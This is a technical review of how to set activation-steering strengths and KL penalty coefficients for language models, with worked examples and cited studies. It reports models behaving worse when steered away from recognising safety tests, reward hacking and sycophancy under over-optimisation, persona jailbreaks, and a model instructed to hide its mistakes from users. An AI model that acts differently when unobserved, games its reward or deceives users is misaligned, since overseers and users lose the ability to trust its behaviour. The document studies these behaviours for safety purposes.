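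The peak can also be very sharp. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that steering towards autonomy or deference had a steadily growing effect until a sudden collapse. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, while high ones produced a new, stable behaviour. A developer who tested three or four strengths and drew a smooth line between them could miss either pattern.

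**Reversed curves** fall as strength increases, when the developer expects them to rise. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that detect a concept very well but suppress it when added. They steered individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens. One vector separated wealth-seeking answers from others with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but adding more of it made Qwen 2.5 14B's answers steadily less wealth-seeking.

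Torop and colleagues identified three reversed vectors for each of 15 combinations of model and concept. Because they were searching for such vectors, their result shows that reversed vectors exist but not how common they are. If the reversal is consistent, changing the sign of the coefficient corrects it.

The average effect can also look normal when steering moves some inputs the wrong way. If steering raises a score by 10 points on 70% of questions and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average gain is 4. In earlier work that Torop and colleagues describe, between 3% and 50% of inputs moved the wrong way for some combinations of model, dataset and layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore measures the share of inputs whose score falls, alongside the average effect. That share matters most for safety, where a developer may care more about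 the questions that got worse than about the average.

**Flat curves** are the easiest to misread, because a faulty vector can produce one even when the model can be steered towards the behaviour. Torop and colleagues tried to make Gemma 3 12B more truthful with a standard method that steers many attention heads at once, all with the same sign. The truthfulness score stayed at 0.71, the same as without steering. When they flipped the sign of the heads that an internal check had marked as reversed, the score rose to 0.82. The heads' effects had probably been cancelling out. Across all their experiments, flipping signs this way improved the result in 27 of 30 cases.

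A curve can also be flat because the strengths tested are too low. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), most features at a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model needed coefficients above the planned range. The outcome may also be too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size.

Safety training can suppress a steering effect until the strength reaches a threshold. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 8B towards toxic language, its summaries did not become toxic until the strength reached about 2, where text quality was also collapsing. But in a smaller Llama model, moderate steering combined with a prompt that encouraged toxicity did produce toxic summaries, although neither did so alone. Finding no effect on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence about what the model will do for a user who is trying to misuse it.

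The same warnings apply to curves for side effects. If a curve is flat, the intervention may be harmless, or the benchmark may be unable to detect the damage.

### How far a sweet spot generalises

The sweet spot of −5 to 5 in Anthropic's study is for MMLU, and later evidence suggests that tests of knowledge and reasoning are poor stand-ins for other side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and measured how each change affected everything else in a set of 18 datasets. Reasoning scores typically moved by less than 2 percentage points, but social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations unnecessarily, got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another.

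Siu and colleagues searched whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 and reported the best setting rather than full dose-response curves. Some of their methods have no coefficient. They also compared results with and without a filter that rejects any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. For refusal and hallucination, removing the filter strengthened the target effect but often more than doubled the side effects. This fits the idea that side effects catch up with benefits as steering gets stronger, but the evidence is indirect because the search could also choose a different layer without the filter.

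Reasoning does suffer when steering is strong enough. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of feature adjustments. On 171 MMLU questions, Llama-8B got 66% right when the prompt asked for the behaviour and 46% with Auto Steer. For Llama-70B, the figures were 87% and 73%. Some of the drop may come from formatting errors, since answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

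The researchers tested only the vendor's recommended strength, so their results don't show how the effects change with strength. A weaker setting might have kept most of the behaviour with much smaller side effects. The comparison also can't establish that the larger model is more robust, because the default setting may be effectively weaker for it. Braun and colleagues, who did vary the strength, found that larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

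One default strength also had very different effects depending on the request. Llama-8B's accuracy stayed at about 61% when Auto Steer made it concise or diplomatic, but fell to 33% when it was steered to be emotional and 25% when steered to be educational. Anthropic's 29 features shared a sweet spot, but they all related to social bias or political ideology and were a tiny sample of the model's millions of features. It would be risky to assume that a feature for humour has the same range.

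Fluency is no better than MMLU as a general warning sign. As Braun and colleagues increased the strength, the summaries began to include invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that was not in the article. They became repetitive only at higher strengths. A developer who lowers the coefficient until the model stops repeating itself could therefore choose a strength at which it still invents facts.

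The best range of coefficients also depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* tested the same coefficients at two nearby layers of a model with 2 billion parameters. The method scales its push with the size of typical activations, which were about 2.5 times as large at the later layer. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times as hard there, and the text became incoherent.

Changing the prompt can also move the range, as the theory predicts. Braun and colleagues used a strength of roughly 1.5 to shift the sentiment of Gemma 12B's summaries by about half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. When the prompt also asked for that sentiment, a strength of 0.5 was enough. If a developer tunes a coefficient on neutral prompts and a customer then adds an instruction in the same direction, the combined effect may be much stronger than anything in the tests.

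The same caution applies when a developer moves a steering vector from a chatbot to an agent, which carries out tasks with tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted dose-response curves in both settings and rejected the assumption that the response is proportional to strength. A vector that is half as effective in an agent as in a chatbot at one strength may be equally effective in both at another strength, or useless in the agent.

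A sweet spot on one benchmark provides an upper limit for the steering coefficient. If MMLU accuracy collapses above a coefficient of 5, developers of a general-purpose assistant have little reason to consider higher values. Below that limit, they still need to measure separately how each side effect that matters changes with the coefficient, with the layer, vector and kinds of prompt they intend to use.

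## Choosing a steering coefficient

Dose-response curves show what each strength does, but a developer still has to pick one. Under most of the rules in use, developers set a limit on some kind of damage and choose the strength that gives the largest target effect within that limit. The loosest limit is the point where somebody notices that the text has gone wrong. The strictest is a statistical bound on lost accuracy, which the chosen strength has to meet again on new questions.

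### The largest strength without visible damage

A model may behave better in a safety test if it recognises the test. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers steered an early version of the model away from recognising tests and looked for worse behaviour. They built three steering vectors from contrasting prompts. The first contrasted agents that do and don't realise they are in a test, the second contrasted outputs that are and aren't under review, and the third contrasted agents that do and don't act differently when watched.

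The researchers scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average length of the activations in the middle layer, and subtracted them at a strength of 0.1. They call this "roughly the maximum" strength at which broken or otherwise unusual outputs stayed negligible. At that strength, the model mentioned being tested less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because it cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

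Researchers have good reason to steer as strongly as possible in an experiment like this. If the steering is too weak, the model still recognises the test, and researchers learn very little from unchanged behaviour. No customer receives the steered answers, so the danger from side effects is that steering makes the model misbehave for an unrelated reason and researchers mistake this for misbehaviour that test recognition had been suppressing.

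To check whether the extra misbehaviour came simply from pushing the activations by that amount, they also steered with vectors unrelated to alignment, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. These had weaker effects, or no statistically significant ones, which is decent evidence that the size of the push was not the only cause.

The control can't detect a side effect specific to the test-recognition vectors. Safety tests are full of suspicious requests, so a vector for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this request is suspicious". Subtracting it could make the model less cautious about misuse whether or not it had recognised the test, which would fit the researchers' finding that the model cooperated more with misuse. A vector about trains has no such overlap, so it would not reveal the problem. A vector for suspicious requests, built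 from prompts with no sign of a test, would be a more informative control.

Unrelated vectors may not be neutral either. gentic.news reports on a replication with GLM-5, a model with public weights, in which such vectors could change behaviour as much as the test-recognition ones. This is a second-hand account of a single model, but if it is right, researchers need a large set of controls, as in Luo and colleagues' test, rather than one or two.

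The rule for choosing the strength doesn't put a number on "negligible", so another team could apply it and arrive at a different strength. Output can also become unreliable before it visibly breaks down. Braun and colleagues found that steered summaries contained invented facts before they became repetitive. And testing a single strength doesn't show whether misbehaviour was still rising at 0.1. If it was, stronger suppression might have revealed more, making the result an underestimate. Repeating the experiment at 0.05 would help settle this.

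### A target coherence score

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, replace judgment by eye with a score. A language model rates the coherence of each steered answer from 0 to 100, and they search for the coefficient at which the average is 80. They start with the range from 0 to 10 and test its midpoint, 5. If average coherence is above 80, they can steer harder, so they search between 5 and 10 next. Otherwise they search between 0 and 5. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. The search only works if coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. They then estimate the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80 from the tested settings whose coherence is just above and below it.

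Choosing each method's coefficient to reach the same coherence is meant to make comparisons between steering methods fair, much as Luo and colleagues did by matching off-target KL. But the result can depend on the target coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. At a coherence of 80, a difference-of-means vector scored 74.8 out of 100 for these traits on average, and a vector trained to make suitable answers more likely scored 70.9. They then repeated the comparison at the coherence of answers from a model that was only instructed to show the trait. This was evidently a stricter target, because every steering method scored lower. The ranking also reversed, with the trained vector scoring 52.3 and the difference-of-means vector 34.8.

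A coherence score also doesn't measure correctness. The judge has instructions to ignore it, so a completely wrong answer can score 100. The average score doesn't show how the damage is distributed, either. An average of 80 can mean slight confusion in every answer, or four perfect answers for every one that is gibberish.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) selects the layer and coefficient that produce the most of the desired trait, among settings that keep at least 90% of the model's normal coherence. One test used steering to restore honesty in a model whose standing instructions were to conceal its own mistakes from users. On Llama-3.3-70B, the paper's three methods raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence at 87 to 89.

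These settings were chosen using single answers. In conversations of five or ten turns, the method that steered every token by the same amount made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies. Two methods that steered only some tokens caused much less repetition. All three had passed the coherence floor, so developers who expect long conversations should measure coherence in long conversations.

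### A cap taken from the model's own activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, set the strength based on where a model's activations normally lie. They had models answer questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, such as editors and ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the characters. Models tended to move away from the assistant along this axis when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further they had moved, the more likely they were to give harmful answers to later requests, although the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

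Their remedy is activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and h·v is the activation's position along it. If τ is 5 and an activation's position is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the position, and τ replaces the steering coefficient as the strength parameter. A higher τ pushes more activations and pushes them further.

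To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured positions along the axis in 912,000 sample answers and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also varied which layers to cap. The 25th percentile gave the best tradeoff between reducing harmful answers and preserving capabilities. With that cap on 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on unmodified models, so a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 35% of them working.

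A percentile is a better unit than a raw coefficient because it adjusts automatically to the size of the activations in each layer and model, but researchers still have to choose which percentile to use. Lu and colleagues chose the percentile and the layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they report the results, which tends to make results look better than they are. They then checked the setting in several case-study conversations, but those don't replace a new set of test questions. They also compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a 3% gain on one could cancel a 3% loss on another.

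The average assistant answer lies at about the 25th percentile, so the cap probably adjusts many normal answers slightly, as well as those that have drifted. The most likely side effect is worse role-play, since the axis points away from it. A novelist who asks the model to speak as a ghost may get a reply that sounds more like a consultant. Lu and colleagues included the emotional intelligence benchmark because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills", but none of the four benchmarks tests how well the model plays a character.

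### Strength that varies with the input

Capping already pushes some tokens harder than others. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a similar ability to existing steering methods. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each layer to tell activations from toxic sentences apart from those of neutral ones, using only 32 sentences of each kind. For ordinary steering it amounts to

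h ← h + g(h)αv

where g(h) is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activation belongs to toxic text. With α = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets a push of 1.8v, and a token with g = 0.05 gets only 0.1v.

The researchers varied α to trace the tradeoff frontier, the settings at which a developer can't reduce toxicity further without more measured damage. They also compared methods under fixed limits on damage. For each method, they chose the least toxic setting among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3% of its original value. The table shows how toxic the models' answers to prompts designed to provoke toxicity were when the researchers steered with a difference-of-means vector.

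| Model | No steering | Steering vector | Same vector with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

This budget is explicit and covers two kinds of damage, but it makes no allowance for measurement error. One of the DSAS settings for Gemma qualified with an MMLU accuracy of 51.51%, when the lower limit was about 51.49%. A different sample of questions could easily have put it below the limit.

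In a small demonstration of why varying the strength helps, researchers steered a model away from mentioning bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Ordinary steering at α = 1 turned a story about an old man with two sons into a passage about computer code. With DSAS, the model continued the story even at α = 2.

Herbster and colleagues vary the strength in a similar way. Their method finds the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations along the steering direction. It leaves a token unchanged if its position ρ is above m, and otherwise moves it by 2α(m − ρ), so tokens further below the boundary move more. At α = 1, this reflects the token across the boundary. The method preserved MMLU accuracy and two measures of chat quality better than a uniform push did.

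Some of this advantage comes from the choice of benchmarks. The DSAS classifier should stay near zero on Wikipedia articles and exam questions, so they test the method where it steers least. Any damage will be concentrated in harmless text that resembles toxic text, such as a message from someone quoting abuse they have received. A benchmark of such messages would be a harder and more useful test. DSAS may also apply almost no steering to toxic content unlike the 32 training sentences. If the classifier can't distinguish toxic from harmless text at all, its estimates stay around one half, and DSAS becomes ordinary steering at about half strength.

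### A bound on lost accuracy, tested on new questions

Raj's procedure allows for error in its own measurements, which none of these rules does. It also uses one set of data to choose a setting and another to test it. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 combinations.

He first chooses a layer for each model and behaviour, based only on how far steering shifts the behaviour. He tries every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1, then nine coefficients from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. He picks the layer with the largest combined shift in both directions.

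Only then does he measure capabilities, on about 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks. These are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). They form the protected suite, the benchmarks on which the procedure explicitly limits losses. For each coefficient and benchmark, he calculates the change in accuracy and a 95% confidence interval around it. The coefficient is acceptable if

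lowest of the three lower bounds ≥ −ε

where ε is the budget, set at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Among the acceptable coefficients, he takes the one with the largest effect on behaviour. Zero is always an option, so the procedure can conclude that the model is better left alone.

He then freezes the setting and tests it on new questions. He keeps it only if the lower bound on its behavioural effect is above zero and all three benchmarks meet the budget again. He doesn't retest a setting that fails. The best of several settings on one set of questions usually owes part of its score to luck, and testing on new questions removes that advantage.

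| Budget | Combinations where zero was best | Nonzero settings | Survived | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour were on average only 0.1 percentage points smaller on the new questions than on the ones used for selection. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour as intended, but only 9 kept within the budget on the new benchmark questions. At the 3-point budget, 48 of 55 settings changed the behaviour as intended, 44 kept within the budget, and 40 did both. Results also differed between models. At the 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five settings passed, but none of Llama 2's three did.

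A neighbouring layer might have nearly the same effect with less damage, but a procedure that chooses the layer on behaviour alone would miss it. Searching over layers and coefficients together could find it, but would require many more comparisons on the same benchmark questions, making it more likely that the chosen setting scored best by chance.

### What a one-point budget demands

The low survival rate at 1 point looks like evidence that steering nearly always does some damage. Much of it could come from the statistics instead. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 8% of 1,500 questions, with as many answers going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Accuracy is the same as before. Each question contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the total change, and the variance per question is 0.08. The standard error of the average change is therefore

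√(0.08/1500) ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points

The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about −1.4 points, which is 1.96 standard errors below zero, so this harmless setting fails a 1-point budget but passes a 3-point one.

In practice, the measured change won't be exactly zero, even for a harmless setting. To pass with a 1-point budget, such a setting needs a measured gain of at least 0.43 points, which happens by chance about 28% of the time. If three benchmarks of this size behaved independently, a harmless setting would pass all three only about 2% of the time with a 1-point budget, compared with about 95% of the time with a 3-point budget.

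The 8% figure is an assumption, and a smaller coefficient would change fewer answers. If measured accuracy stays the same, a setting meets the 1-point budget on 1,500 questions when it changes fewer than about 3.9% of the answers. A developer could also use more questions. A harmless setting that changes 8% of answers would need roughly 8,400 questions to have a 90% chance of passing a single benchmark at 1 point.

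Raj acknowledges that the result at 1 point may partly reflect conservative bounds. The spacing of the coefficients probably contributes too, because the smallest nonzero coefficient he tested was 0.5. When the procedure chose zero, a value such as 0.2 might still have been acceptable. If damage grows with the square of the strength, as it does for small strengths in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, 0.2 would do about a sixth as much damage as 0.5.

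A looser budget has the opposite weakness. With the same 8% of changed answers, a setting that really lowers accuracy on one benchmark by 1.5 points would pass the 3-point limit there slightly more than half the time. A developer should therefore base the budget on how much loss is acceptable, rather than loosening it until some settings pass, and then collect enough questions to measure a loss of that size.

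### Losses outside the protected suite

Raj tested the settings he had chosen at the 3-point budget on two capabilities he had not used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, more than three times the loss he had allowed on any protected benchmark.

The maths result is imprecise because it rests on only 64 questions. If a fifth of the answers change with no net loss, the confidence interval extends about 11 points in each direction, so the test could easily miss a real loss of 10 points in one setting. Only 14 of the 56 settings had an interval entirely below zero. The average over all 56 is steadier, but every setting was tested on the same 64 questions, which limits how far the average applies to other maths problems.

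A large loss in maths is still plausible. The protected benchmarks are multiple choice, while a maths problem requires the model to write out several steps, with steering applied at every token. An early mistake can spoil the rest of the solution. It would be sensible to include at least one task with long written answers in the protected suite.

The suite also contains no harmful requests, so the procedure could not detect a change in how often a model helps with a crime.

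The target effect was also less reliable outside the original format. Raj had chosen the settings on questions with two possible answers, then had the models write freely in response to 24 prompts per behaviour. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4. Steering worked in both directions for sycophancy, with average scores of 1.35 when he steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when he steered towards it. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer who relied on the two-choice results and deployed the setting against hallucination might therefore have made it slightly worse.

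When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusing, 7 of its 24 written answers were still running after 4,096 tokens, as were 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. Both settings had met the 3-point budget when he chose them. Looking for broken output, Anthropic's cruder rule, would have caught this quickly, so that check is worth keeping even alongside a formal bound.

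## The KL penalty and how far to optimise a learned reward

A developer can change a steering coefficient between one answer and the next, but changing the KL penalty coefficient β means training the model again, so a search like Raj's over many settings takes a lot of compute. The developer can work out mathematically much of what a given β will do, but much less about which β is best, because that depends on the errors in the reward.

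### What β does to the model

Training with a KL penalty maximises

E[r] − β · D(P‖Q)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward, and P and Q are again the model in training and the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, which Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

P(y) = Q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The best model is therefore the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards answers y with higher rewards. The steering formula for Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simple language model has the same form, with a word's log-odds in place of the reward and α in place of 1/β.

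Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer 1% of the time, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 7% and gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At β = 0.1, a fifth of that value, it multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the probability to 99.6% and makes the divergence almost 60 times as large, at 4.6 nats.

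For rewards of 0 or 1 there is a shortcut, which *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applies to image generators: training to the optimum adds 1/β to the log-odds of success. With it, one can see what a single β does from different starting points. This is β = 0.1:

| Probability in the reference model | Probability after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 0.69 nats |
| 1% | 99.6% | 4.6 nats |
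| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |

β is a price, not a distance. It fixes how much reward the model must gain for each extra nat, and the model moves as far as is worthwhile at that price. In the first row there is little left to gain, and in the last the gain costs too much.

The effect of a given KL coefficient β also depends on the scale of the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore uses a relative penalty, β divided by that scale. Few rewards have a natural scale, since the units of a trained reward model are arbitrary. A β from one paper means little in another unless both report how widely rewards vary among the reference model's answers.

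Developers can instead set the KL divergence directly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that many training runs adjust β as they go to keep the divergence near a target. This removes the dependence on the reward's scale, but developers still have to choose the target.

### Where more optimisation starts to hurt

Because the proxy reward is imperfect, lowering β can eventually make answers worse. Optimising past that point is known as over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models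 against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training: the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

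best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to 10. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/2b for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented constants of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 answers, and the whole gain is gone by 16 nats. The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times.

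One riddle from the experiments shows what can go wrong. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a rambling sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (with 30,000 answers, the gold score recovered to 0.55), and the smooth curves appear only in averages.

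For the curve to turn down, the proxy must become systematically wrong, because random noise doesn't explain the fall. If the noise is independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real, however hard one optimises. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the systematic error to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every length it saw.

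Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be used for the other.

The most important result for choosing β is that, at any given KL divergence, models trained with a penalty had the same gold score as those trained without one, although their proxy score was higher. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. If that holds generally, a developer can skip the search over β, save the model at regular intervals during one run, and keep the version with the best true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. It also concerns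 only the gold score, so it doesn't show whether the penalty prevents unintended traits that no reward measures.

Sycophancy, for example, can get worse well before the peak. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, stronger optimisation makes flattery more common. This trend can reverse when optimisation is strong, because a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate. Sycophancy measured at a large β may therefore be a poor guide to sycophancy at a small β.

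### Training directly on preferences

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns the exact solution around to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. It then trains on pairs of answers, w being the one people preferred and l the one they rejected, with the loss

−ln σ(β · [ln(P(w)/Q(w)) − ln(P(l)/Q(l))])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model towards w and away from l. A smaller β again means a larger change, because for the model to assign a 90% probability to w being the preferred answer, the bracket must equal 2.2/β, which is 4.4 at β = 0.5 and 22 at β = 0.1.

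Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even when there is no reward model to exploit. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers and doesn't reward widening it further.

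Rafailov and colleagues report two findings that make β harder to choose. First, among models of the same size, win rate had little or no relationship with the training loss or with how accurately the model ranked preference pairs, so a developer can't use either to decide when to stop training. Second, under a tighter KL budget, an answer's length explained more of which answers had become more likely. They suggest that a model with little room to change picks up the simplest pattern in the data. A cautious β may therefore produce a small change that is largely a bias towards length.

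### How the best distance depends on the data

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the task as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, using M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and prove that

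gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Up to a point, more KL allows more gain. Beyond ln(1 + 2pM), the data contain too little information for further movement to help even in the best case, and with a real proxy it may do harm.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats. However, nobody knows p for a real system, so the rule is useful for adjusting a budget that already works, but not for choosing the first one.

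Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain on each dataset closely followed the square root of ln M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted just as well. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the exact solution. They did not involve training a language model, which is where β is hardest to set.

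### When the penalty cannot help

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can guarantee good results when the reward contains errors. They write the proxy reward as

U = V + X

where V is true utility and X is error. The answer depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it seems to for stock market returns.

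Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, and the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. A model that raises this probability to 1%, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains at least 10 in average reward with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Rarer answers can give the same gain with even less divergence. Raising the probability of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of just 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, either change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

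The argument also requires true utility to be light-tailed, so that a model with a tiny KL divergence can have only slightly more utility than the reference model. There are then models with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no real improvement, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Raising β does not rule them out, because β multiplies a KL divergence that is already close to zero.

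This proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed β would increase both reward and KL divergence, and possibly utility as well. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence to a fixed limit. Once the reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further within that limit may be to make the rare exploits more extreme and let ordinary answers get worse.

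If the error is light-tailed, the conclusion can reverse. When the error is also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, a weaker penalty is better, because the utility of the best model provably grows without bound as β falls towards zero.

The weak point is the assumption that errors in the learned reward are independent of an answer's true quality. The errors might average zero at every level of quality, but be large for mediocre answers and absent for excellent ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in quality.

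The researchers also measured the tails of real reward models. Scores from a model built on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal across 30,000 sequences of random tokens, as did Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. Producing the best one they found 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

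These tests are reassuring about one failure, though they cover only two fairly small reward models, and a better search might find higher scores. They also leave unexplained why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation at all. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are not independent, so that the answers a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. If so, a developer can't choose β from the shape of a reward model's tail.

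A reward with an upper limit rules out the heavy-tailed case. The limit has no downside when answers are either right or wrong, but it could cause a new problem for an AI that trades shares, because training on capped profits gives the model no incentive to avoid ruin more than a large loss.

### Finding the turning point

Developers who can measure true reward on a sample don't need a theory of its errors. HedgeTune, from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses such a sample to choose n for best-of-n. The developer collects answers, scores each with both the proxy and the true reward, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. The answer that best-of-n picks has a percentile with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its expected true reward is

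f(n) = ∫ t(u) · nuⁿ⁻¹ du

where t(u) is the true reward of answers at percentile u. HedgeTune finds the n at which the slope of f is zero and rounds it to a whole number.

Suppose an answer's quality equals its percentile under the proxy up to 0.95, but the 5% of answers that the proxy scores highest are worthless. A single random answer then has an expected quality of 0.45. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers works best at n = 4, where expected quality is 0.62. At n = 16 it falls to 0.39, which is worse than not using the reward model.

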